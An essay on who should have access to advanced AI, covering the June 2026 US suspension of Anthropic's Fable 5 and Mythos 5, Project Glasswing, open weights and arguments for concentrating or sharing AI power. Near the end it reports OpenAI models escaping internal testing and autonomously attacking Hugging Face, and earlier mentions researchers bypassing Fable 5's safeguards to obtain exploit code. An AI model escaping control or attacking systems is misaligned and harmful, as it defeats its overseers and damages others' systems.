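Project Deal suggests the opposite. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices, while the choice of model mattered a lot. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between the two findings. The results of the two experiments probably differ because people in the car experiment had to write a whole strategy, while people in Project Deal only had to answer Claude's questions. If so, a short interview could remove much of the advantage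 of being good at writing instructions, and a public AI service could offer one at little cost.

People also misjudge what kind of help serves them best. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment with 243 people, participants preferred an AI adviser over one that negotiated for them, but groups gained most when they could delegate. The AI's proposals created more value for the group than people's own, whichever kind of help was available. People with an adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions, and so lost much of the benefit.

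### Does AI narrow the gap between workers?

Some workplace evidence is more encouraging. In the studies that Sharp and colleagues cite, AI helped less experienced staff most, perhaps because a novice has more to learn from good suggestions than an expert does.

Most of this research began before 2025, when AI mainly made suggestions to a person who did the work. Workers who had AI in these studies also generally had the same tool, so the results support giving everyone access but don't show how someone with a basic AI would fare against someone with a better one. A field experiment with entrepreneurs in Kenya, which Sharp and colleagues also cite, found that even equal access had uneven effects.

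The gap between novices and veterans at a company can also close because the company stops hiring novices. According to Sharp and colleagues, studies of the whole economy have found relative stability, but studies of industries exposed to AI have found that companies hired fewer junior staff while keeping or adding senior ones. AI can't help a junior programmer catch up with her colleagues if no one hires her.

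There is much less evidence about agents that do the work themselves. In the car experiment, one of the closest tests, delegation didn't make people's results more equal. But that experiment involved bargaining, where one person's gain is another's loss, so agents might still narrow gaps in ordinary work, such as preparing accounts.

### Where is a basic AI enough?

A basic AI is enough when its usefulness doesn't depend on what other people's AI can do. That is often true of learning, medical advice and form-filling, and rarely true of bargaining, litigation, politics and security, though each activity has exceptions.

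| Activity | Is a basic AI enough? | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Yes, if it teaches well | An exam that admits only the top candidates |
| Medical advice | Yes, if it is accurate | Patients competing for a scarce appointment |
| Form-filling | Yes, if everyone who qualifies gets the benefit | A grant with a fixed number of awards |
| Bargaining | It can prevent ruinous deals but not unequal ones | A shop that charges everyone the same price |
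| Litigation | It helps, but a better-equipped opponent keeps an advantage | A case that turns on one clear document |
| Politics | Rarely, because one side's influence reduces the other's | A vote that everyone needs help to understand |
| Security | No, if attackers can find flaws that defenders can't | Software that its maker has already secured for everyone |

The exceptions for the first three activities all involve too few places, appointments or awards for everyone. A government can sometimes remove the competition by providing more of them. For example, if every student who reached a certain standard could study medicine, a basic AI tutor that got students to that standard would be enough.

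Even where the gap matters, a minimum level of AI can do a lot of good. In the contest formula, a tenant who faces a landlord with 8 units has no chance of winning with 0 units, a 20 percent chance with 2 and a 33 percent chance with 4, so the first 2 units help her more than the next 2. Something similar seems to be true of lawyers. Frazier reports that representation in removal proceedings makes people 35 percentage points less likely to be removed. An AI that gave tenants and others with little legal help even part of that benefit would be well worth having, however good their opponents' AI was.

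### A minimum or a limit on the gap?

In contests, a guaranteed minimum level of AI may not protect people for long if their opponents' AI keeps improving. Whether a tenant has enough legal help, for example, depends partly on how much her landlord has. This makes legal help a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much others have. As Cass explains, philosophers have used positional goods to argue that even people who think justice requires only enough for everyone, or only priority for the worst off, have reason to want some goods shared equally, or not too unequally.

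The simplest way to limit the gap is to cap the stronger side's AI. If the landlord could use only 2 units, each side would have an even chance. But he would also lose three-quarters of his AI capability for everything else, including planning repairs that his tenants want. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps on agents could hold back innovation. A cap does less harm if it applies only within the contest, as when a court limits the length of each side's arguments.

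Another approach is to match agents so that they deal only with others of similar capability. This might work in a large market for second-hand goods, where a seller with a basic agent could find plenty of buyers with similar agents. It wouldn't help a pensioner whose village has only one phone network. Liang and Xu's results also suggest that whoever matched the agents would have to test them on bargaining, because a model can be strong in general and still be bad at selling.

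Sometimes it's easier to change the rules so that capability matters less. If a phone company has to publish one price for each contract and offer it to everyone, its agent can't charge the pensioner more just because his agent bargains badly. The company might still use AI to find the most profitable price, but it would have to charge good bargainers that price too.

A government can't rely on complaints to enforce whichever rule it chooses if the losing side doesn't notice that it got a worse deal. A regulator could instead send agents of different quality to buy the same phone contract and compare what they pay. Sharp and colleagues recommend similar tests to compare free agents with premium ones.

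A government could also guarantee people a fixed proportion of their opponent's capability. In the contest formula, someone with half as much capability as their opponent has a one in three chance of winning, however strong the opponent becomes. A fixed minimum gets cheaper as the price of AI falls, but this guarantee could become more expensive every year, because the government would have to keep up with whatever the other side bought. The government might be able to afford it only for a few contests where losing does the most damage, such as evictions, criminal trials and appeals against the loss of benefits.

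## Is access enough if someone else can withdraw it?

A tenant whose AI is as good as her landlord's is still in a weak position if someone else can switch hers off the night before their hearing. Most users of advanced AI rent it from a company, and every company answers to a government. In June 2026, the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models, and all their users lost access within hours.

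### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive computer security.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working. Anthropic's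 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, complained that the government had given no specific details of its concern.

The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the bypass as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass minor, and later tested eight weaker models, including two of OpenAI's and one Chinese model, all of which could write the same exploit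 code.

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would first offer its new model GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the administration had requested this. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

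### The government's power over Anthropic

Domination means being able to interfere more or less at will, so the government could have been right about Fable 5 and still have had too much power over Anthropic.

Very little seems to have constrained the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Published rules gave Anthropic no warning either. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an executive order inviting developers to show new models to the government before release. The R Street Institute points out that this order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, which the Commerce Department then imposed on one company. The government's power over Anthropic was highly arbitrary by Lovett's standard, because so few effective public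 rules governed it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic.

The law did set some limits, but it isn't clear how firm they were. The department relied partly on a power to require licences where there is a risk of military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia, and applied it to every foreigner in the world, including Canadians. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although in 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the software stays where it is. Congress is considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

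Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests the government might reply that letting foreign laboratories use a model may in effect give them the technology, because they can ask it huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as releasing the technology, even though engineers can, with some effort, work backwards from the program to its source code. Loveless, an export lawyer, is more sympathetic to the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), because export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology.

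Even a legally doubtful order can be hard to overturn. People usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the U.S. Code exempts export controls from that act's main provisions, including those on judicial review. An earlier export law had a similar exemption, and ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under that law as "final and unreviewable". Challengers can still bring narrower claims, such as that an agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, brought such a claim on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that some of the company's developers are Canadians working from Canada. The government lifted the controls a week later. The lawsuit may have added to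 the pressure from negotiations, bad publicity and the risk of damaging the American AI industry.

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, officials had attacked the company in public, which gave the courts evidence of motive. In her August ruling, Judge Lin found "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A confidential letter that gives few reasons leaves a judge much less evidence of motive.

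The government's power also affected companies that had received no letter. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after a request, and Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, dedicated staff and a share of its computing power. Republicans would see this as deference to someone who can hurt you. But Anthropic may partly have agreed with the government, since days before the letter arrived its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's cooperation came from conviction, because a company in its position would have reason to make the same promises either way.

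This argument is consistent with giving the government power over AI developers. Anyone who fears what a developer could do with a very strong model will want the state to be able to stop the developer. But republicans would object that in June officials could use this power without first having to meet a published standard or convince anyone independent.

### Anthropic's power over its users

Anthropic cut off its users in June because the law required it to exclude foreigners and it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Ordinarily, though, the company can choose to end or change a service, within its contracts. A developer that withdraws a model after people have organised their work around it removes an option they had, unlike a developer that never offered one.

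This matters more when it is harder to switch models. A student who had used Fable 5 for essays could move to another Anthropic model, or to one of OpenAI's, the same evening. Legion told the court that the harm to its business was "existential", because competitors would gain ground it could never recover. Litigants tend to describe their losses in strong terms, and Legion's American competitors had lost Fable 5 too. Still, a company that builds its product on one model has a good reason, which the student lacks, to stay on friendly terms with whoever controls that model.

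By Pettit's test, Anthropic probably doesn't dominate the student. At worst, it can inconvenience her, and her basic liberties don't depend on Fable 5. Legion is a harder case. If Anthropic could ruin the firm by cutting it off, and Legion's owners kept quiet about Anthropic's faults for that reason, they would be acting only with Anthropic's permission. Contract law, competition law and the availability of similar models weaken this power, but they would weaken it less if one developer's model became far better than the rest.

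### Project Glasswing and the power to choose

Anthropic had been choosing who could use a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, since April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names the first partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The company offered them up to $100 million in free use. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It chose organisations where an attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

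This was a great deal of power for a private company to have, but the alternatives in April were poor. A general release would have let attackers strike before hospitals and banks had repaired their software. If Anthropic had released the model to no one, the flaws would have stayed in place. Anthropic also expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A lottery would have been more impartial, but it might have given the model to a retail chain and left out the maker of an operating system. The government had no established procedure for choosing. Giving the model first to organisations whose software protects the most people was a sensible rule, and most of the people who benefited never used the model themselves.

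This defence works better for an emergency than for a permanent arrangement, because the longer a company keeps choosing, the more time people have had to set up something better. Madhavi Singh, writing for the competition-policy publication ProMarket, objected that Google could secure its browser while rival browsers had to wait, and that large security firms had an advantage over the small ones Anthropic left out. She also found the selection criteria unclear, though Anthropic explained them more fully in June. Singh suspected that the alleged danger might partly be marketing, which is harder to believe now that the partners have found so many flaws. She proposed that Anthropic ask the Justice Department to review the arrangement, as medical suppliers did when they worked together during the COVID-19 pandemic.

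Refusing to help someone isn't interference on Pettit's definition, so an excluded bank can't claim to be dominated merely because Anthropic didn't give it the model. But if attackers will soon have an equally good model, Anthropic could demand almost anything in return for access, and a bank that couldn't safely refuse would be dominated. There is no evidence that Anthropic used its position in this way. Even so, the criterion it published for choosing partners didn't check its power by Lovett's standard or Pettit's, because nobody outside the company could enforce it.

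In October, Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. This is fairer than making them wait for an invitation, but the company still decides who gets access. In April, it had suggested that an independent body might eventually take over Project Glasswing's work. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, an online essay, compares such a body with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every American nuclear utility joined after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The comparison is useful only up to a point, because the utilities joined to make one another's plants safer, whereas a body that allocates AI decides between members and outsiders. If its board included only organisations that already had the model, the small security firms in Singh's example would be no better off.

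The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects to the whole strategy of restricting access, arguing that it could strengthen a few governments and companies while diverting money from repairing software. Project Glasswing did pay for repairs, so restricting access can be compatible with funding them. Still, a hospital with well-maintained computers has less need for anyone to grant it access.

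### What other countries concluded

The British government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's new models when it lost access to them. Three days after the order, leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France. The policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that the six members other than the United States were "quite annoyed and upset". French President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged the fear that someone might use the models for attacks, but called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist" (Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI*).

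Newsday (2026) reports that the dispute increased European distrust of American dominance in AI. It gave a new argument to Europeans who want "digital sovereignty", a country's ability to run its essential technology without another country's permission. Buying chips is not enough to achieve this. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) connects access to frontier AI with the capacity of a country's institutions. For example, a ministry with its own data centre but no engineers would still have to rely on a foreign company to run it.

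At the G7, governments also tried to secure access to American models. At dinner on the first evening, several delegations suggested to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that allied countries or their companies could become "trusted partners" and keep their access (The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*). Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Reuters' *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). Allies did need such an arrangement, since the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were all American. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington about its foreign partners. Until it succeeded, those partners had to look for flaws in their software without a model their American counterparts could use.

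A trusted-partner scheme would improve access but might not make it secure. If Washington decides who is trusted and can change its mind, each partner has a reason to avoid annoying it. A treaty would be better than such a scheme if it listed the grounds for suspension and let an independent panel judge disputes, though the United States could still withdraw from the treaty.

China made a different offer, mainly to developing countries. As the G7 met, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a planned organisation for cooperation on AI. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) describes Beijing as offering cheap or free models. For domination, the price matters less than how the models are supplied. If Kenya's health ministry downloads the weights of a Chinese model, Beijing can't take them back, but if it uses a free service running in Chinese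 data centres, it depends on Beijing much as Legion depended on Washington. A developing country with both offers has some bargaining power, provided it can switch between them.

### Can one state dominate another?

Pettit thinks that the domination of a state matters when the state represents its people, even though a state, unlike a person, has no life of its own to lead. If Danish voters elect a government to tax foreign technology companies, and it drops the tax because the US government might cut off the AI that runs Danish hospitals, the voters have lost some control over their own country. The same threat to a dictatorship would not take control away from its people, because they had none, though losing the hospital systems could hurt them just as badly.

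Did the United States have this kind of power in 2026? It had shown that it could remove a model from every country in one evening, and no foreign court could have stopped it. Foreign governments were more vulnerable than Anthropic, which could at least lobby Congress and sue. But the order left foreigners with all of Anthropic's other models and those of its American and Chinese rivals. There is no evidence that Washington used the suspension to demand anything from another government. Losing two models for 19 days was an inconvenience for most countries, and few would have changed their laws to prevent it.

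Dependence can also be mutual. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips, so Europe could retaliate if the United States cut off its access to American AI. But using this reciprocal power would damage both sides, as it usually does, and most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

In June 2026, AI therefore gave some states real but limited power over others. That power will grow if foreign hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on models that only American companies can supply. A country that waits until then to look for an alternative may need American permission to switch.

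### Due process before withdrawal

The least disruptive remedy is to let companies and governments keep control of access, but make them follow rules before they withdraw it. A contract could require a developer to give three months' notice before it retires a model, and forbid it from cutting off customers for criticising it. This would help Legion against Anthropic, but not against the government, because no contract can require a company to disobey the law.

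Rozenshtein wants Congress to set proper standards and a defined process for government action. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, if the process is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". One objection is that attackers could act before a hearing takes place. If a model really can help them disable a power grid, officials need to act the same day.

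A time limit would answer much of this objection. American federal judges who issue an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side must normally limit it to 14 days. A similar rule for AI would have let the government suspend Fable 5 on 12 June, but required it to persuade a judge by 26 June to extend the suspension. The judge could have asked why weaker models that could write the same code were still on sale. Kessler resisted calls for more rules at the July hearing, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be right about security, but with more rules businesses would at least know what could make them lose access.

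Even with due process, people would still depend on a government for access. It could end that access if it had good evidence, as it should be able to, and foreigners would have no vote on the standards it applied.

### Several suppliers and open weights

Marcus Burnside, a lawyer who advises businesses on the suspension, recommends that they identify a comparable model in advance and design their systems so that they can switch to it. This would have been enough for most of Anthropic's customers in June. It works less well if every alternative comes from the same country, because one government may be able to restrict them all. OpenAI restricted its newest model the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned, so a foreign company that wanted the latest American AI would have gained little from having accounts with both companies.

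Open weights protect against withdrawal better than any hosted service, but the holder still needs somewhere to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a thousand gigabytes. Just holding it would take 32 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, and serving many users at once would take more. Anyone who rents those cards from Amazon or Microsoft depends on a cloud company instead of a developer. Buyers outside the United States may need American permission, since the US government has used the same kind of confidential letter to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

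An open model can be valuable even to someone who hardly ever uses it, because it limits what they lose if a hosted model is withdrawn. Suppose a hospital saves $100,000 a month with the best hosted model and could save $70,000 with an older open model on its own machines. Without the older model, losing the service would cost the hospital $100,000 a month. With it, the loss would be only $30,000, so the hospital would accept at most that much in higher prices or worse terms to avoid being cut off. By Lovett's measure, the hospital is less dependent on the service because leaving would cost it less. This protection shrinks if hosted models improve much faster than open ones. Whether developers should release weights at all also depends on how dangerous the models are.

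### Public provision and a right of access

A government could build its own data centres and run models for its citizens, so that they wouldn't depend on private developers. But this would let ministers decide who can use AI, so an opposition party planning its campaign might prefer to depend on a company. Public provision reduces domination only if ministers can't read people's requests or cut off their critics. Many countries give public broadcasters and universities some independence for similar reasons. Several states could also share a data centre so that no single government could close it, though they would still have to buy chips and might have to license the model from abroad.

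The remaining possibility is a legal right of access. Electricity companies in many countries must serve anyone who pays and can't disconnect a household without warning. A similar duty on AI companies would protect customers who had criticised them.

A right to AI access could cover the best model available or only an adequate one. The first would make it hard for a developer to withdraw a model that turned out to be unsafe. June's suspension would not have violated the second, because Anthropic's other models still worked. The weaker right seems more reasonable for most people, since they need reliable help with letters, benefits claims and medical questions. But it would do little for a business like Legion that needs the best model to compete.

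A right to access also needs a court that can enforce it against whoever withdraws access. Legion could go to a court in Washington because it is an American company. A Danish court could order an AI company to keep serving Danish patients, but if the company's own government had forbidden this, the order would do little to keep the service running, and the hospital would need another model and the machines to run it.

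## Do the dangers of wide access outweigh the reasons for it?

A court that orders an AI company to keep serving patients assumes that the service is safe to provide, which may not be true for some models. If a model could help almost anyone start an epidemic, even patients who would benefit from using it might prefer that very few people have access. The arguments from domination and distributive justice would still give reasons to share access, but the danger might outweigh them.

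### When attack is easier than defence

A weapon favours offence when doing a given amount of damage with it costs less than preventing that damage. An online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, argues that advanced AI could plausibly make such weapons cheap. Defenders have to guard every target because an attacker can pick the weakest. An attacker facing a country prepared for one epidemic can release two. A country that spends heavily on missile defence can still lose a city to a bomb in a shipping container.

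Defence has the advantage in some fields. Encrypting a message, for example, takes very little computing power, while breaking good encryption takes more than anyone has. The essay accepts this, but points out that wide access is safe only if defence has the advantage in every field, because one cheap weapon that nobody can stop would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Simple arithmetic supports this worry. Suppose a model is worth $500 a year to each user, but a user could misuse it to start an epidemic costing $10 trillion. The benefits of access exceed the expected cost only if fewer than one user in 20 billion does this each year ($10 trillion ÷ $500), and the world has fewer than half that many people. Even if the worst misuse cost only $10 billion, the limit would be one user in 20 million, and no company can screen its customers that well.

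Delay makes the problem worse. As training gets cheaper, more people can build a dangerous model, and a government that wants to stop them has to watch more of the population. The essay therefore favours early control by a central authority, and predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take over the leading laboratories. Ordinary people could still use AI that discovered new medicines, as long as the authority made sure that the AI refused to design weapons.

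This argument supports limiting who controls advanced AI, but not who benefits from it. It answers much of the distributive justice complaint, since a poor patient could get the new medicine. But everyone else would depend on the goodwill of two governments. The essay suggests that this might be tolerable, because giving everyone a comfortable life would cost the powerful so little that only a few of them would need to care.

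One reader replied that many people want power over others more than they want to help them. The reader argues that ordinary people gained political rights because firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and that they will keep those rights only while they can hurt the powerful. The reader even welcomes cheap weapons that favour attack. This is a harsher version of Harrington's case for a citizen army. The argument applies poorly to epidemics, because a virus is harder to aim than a gun and would probably kill the attacker's neighbours before it reached the powerful.

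### Would a secure ruler become a better one?

In an argument published online in August 2026, one author goes further and defends leaving superintelligence in the hands of one person or a small group. The author would like many people to have today's models, and even models that are dangerous in ordinary ways. The argument applies only to AI that could take over the world, invent superweapons or quickly build still stronger AI.

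According to this argument, power has seemed to corrupt people because no ruler has ever been secure. Kings had to fight for their thrones and often expected to die if they lost them. They took other people's land and labour because they wanted more wealth, and their advisers told them what they wanted to hear. One Soviet official promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, no shortages and an honest adviser. Most people wish others well when doing so requires little sacrifice, so after decades of safety and reflection, most of these rulers would become better people. The author puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent and the risk of a very bad one at 1 to 10 percent, but stresses how uncertain these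 estimates are.

The other half of the argument is that a world where many people had self-improving AI would be unstable. Whoever first used it to build a better AI or a new weapon might defeat everyone else, so the most ruthless would have an advantage. Earlier balances of power lasted partly because nobody could invent new weapons so quickly. Preventing such a takeover would require monitoring what everyone did with their computers and factories, and whoever did the monitoring would end up ruling anyway.

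Some replies concern consequences. The people who win a contest for absolute power are unlikely to be typical, and they might do terrible things before they felt secure. The author accepts both points but thinks the ruler's later improvement matters more. There is no direct evidence that a ruler would improve, because nobody has ever held absolute power securely. A ruler who disliked honest advice could also tell the AI to flatter him.

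The estimated risk of 1 to 10 percent is high for an outcome that could be permanent. But a single ruler could still be the safer choice if wide access really did give everyone the means to cause a catastrophe, because small risks add up across many users.

But the instability of wide access is a reason to keep certain abilities from most people, which doesn't require an absolute ruler. Several institutions could share control of the AI and answer to voters. The author agrees that democratic control would be much better, so the argument is more convincing as an objection to wide access than as a defence of a ruler nobody can remove.

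The reply from domination doesn't depend on how the ruler would behave. Security is supposed to make the ruler kind, but the ruler is secure because no one can effectively check them, and without a check even the kindest ruler is a master. However, republicans can't simply prefer wide access, because people who can all destroy one another also live at one another's mercy. They could accept temporary control by a few if the alternative were extinction, since extinction would leave no one whose freedom could be protected. They would then want to know what would make the few give up control.

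### What restriction costs

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. They think it would fail because many organisations already know how to train capable models and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce the limits.

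They also think restriction would make societies more fragile. It would leave fewer companies in the market, so more hospitals and banks would rely on the same model, and a single flaw could expose them all. Computer worms spread in a similar way in the 2000s through machines running Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on secrecy would also be unprepared if someone stole or leaked a restricted model.

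Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. In the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and helping schools and power companies find flaws in their software. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict because criminals might use it. The government eventually dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

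Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest for computer security. Free automated tools have for years found security flaws far faster than people can, and they became a core part of defence. But they concede that early internet attacks briefly upset the balance between attack and defence, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that AI could do so again. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and Project Glasswing is evidence for this.

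For biology, their case depends on the steps an attacker must still take without AI's help, such as obtaining materials and equipment and learning practical skills. A future model that could guide a novice through the practical work would weaken the skills barrier, but not the others. Recovery is also harder, because no country can vaccinate its people as quickly as a company can update its software.

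Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some measures they favour, such as open model releases, would make a superintelligence harder to control if one existed. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is possible with a subsidy or a hosted service, but not with open weights, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them.

Others worry more about what restriction does to liberty and research. In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak rejects both rule by a benevolent AI and a world where only governments and a few laboratories have advanced AI. Barak works on AI safety and takes the risks seriously, but warns that governments have often used real threats to take away freedoms. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, for instance, but Barak thinks the threat didn't justify the loss of liberty. (Barak wrote the essay after a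 discussion with OpenAI's Sam Altman, but says it doesn't represent the views of Altman, OpenAI or Harvard.) The essay is a good warning against seeking perfect safety, but it gives little help in deciding who should use a model that can design a weapon.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski adds that safety depends on people finding one another's mistakes, which is difficult if only staff at a few companies can study the best models. Konwinski proposes a research commons that would give independent scientists the computing power and models they need. This would widen access for research without giving everyone the weights.

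Restricting access to a model also doesn't protect outsiders from the model itself. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the attackers were OpenAI models that had escaped from internal testing.

### Should a model be public before it builds its successor?

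Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had the model for at least 90 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a waiting period without public release, starting at 60 to 90 days. Under Patel's version, a company could take as long as it needed to add safeguards before release. The public model could also refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that.

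Patel expects the gap between private and public models to grow without such a rule. Releasing a model takes legal work, safeguards and customer support, all of which slow a company's research. Releasing a model that replaces many workers might also provoke the public or the government. Patel cites an estimate, from a leaked investment letter, that Anthropic itself now accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. If that is right, the company's dependence on its customers is becoming a weaker check on what it does.

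A 90-day rule would strengthen other checks by giving police forces, rival companies and outside researchers time to use and study a model before its developer moved on to a better one. Brinton would forbid companies to do research with any unreleased model, and expects the ban to make progress more visible and slow the race between companies without costing them much revenue.

One objection to wide access is that some models are too dangerous to release. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies already think this about models they have. Patel replies that if a company can't trust a model with the public, it certainly shouldn't trust that model to build an even more capable one.

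This reply is good if the danger comes from the model but weaker if it comes from users. A hospital can trust its pharmacists with morphine and still refuse to leave it at the front desk. Similarly, a perfectly obedient model might be safe with trained staff and deadly in the hands of a terrorist. Patel argues that monitoring good enough for AI research would also catch the terrorist. But a company can watch its own researchers much more closely than it can watch outside users, and a terrorist can spread a project over many innocent-looking requests.

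Still, the rule doesn't force a company to release anything. The company could withhold a dangerous model, as long as it didn't use the model to build the next one. But it might be tempted to release the model too early so that it could continue its research. Someone outside the company would therefore have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds most of Patel's case convincing but suspects that ninety days without incident would also be limited evidence of safety. If the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, its behaviour with customers won't show how it behaves when doing that research. The rule is better at making private capabilities public than at proving that a model is ready to build its successor.

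### What Amodei and Altman want

Amodei and Altman seem to take opposite sides. Business Today reports that Altman called broad access the safest and most equitable path and warned against concentrating advanced AI in one company or nation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development but not stop it, partly so that authoritarian states don't build advanced AI first. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he would block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities unless safety has improved to match.

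Altman and Amodei are closer than this suggests. Both run companies that sell some models and keep better ones for internal use. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman responded favourably when Amodei first called for a slowdown, in September. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and would delay training its next one by at least six weeks.

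Each man's position suits his company. OpenAI makes money when more people use its models. Anthropic is winning the race, as Karpf points out, and the leader may have the least to lose from rules that slow everyone down. Anthropic completed an $81 billion share offering eleven days before it announced the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that its shares rose on news of the delay. Investors evidently didn't think that caution would ruin the company.

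None of this shows that either man is insincere or wrong. Amodei supports some rules that could cost Anthropic money. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that following AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness, and that states should be free to adopt stricter rules than the federal government. But both men's interests are a good reason not to let either of them decide how much access everyone else should have.

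### Three ways to weigh the reasons

One approach is to add up the harms and benefits, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability. This counts everyone who might gain or lose, including people who would never use the model. But the probabilities are hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can learn from millions of past car accidents and poker players can calculate their odds, but nobody has comparable records or precise models for AI catastrophes. Estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The calculation also leaves out domination unless someone decides how many lives or dollars avoiding it is worth.

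Another approach is to treat access, or at least the uses of AI that protect people from domination, as a right that may be restricted only to prevent grave danger. Similarly, the police may not search every house in a city to reduce burglary slightly, but they may clear a street after a gas leak. This approach prevents small benefits to many people from outweighing something very important to a few. However, it leaves open how likely a catastrophe must be to count as a grave danger, and the people whom a catastrophe might kill have rights too.

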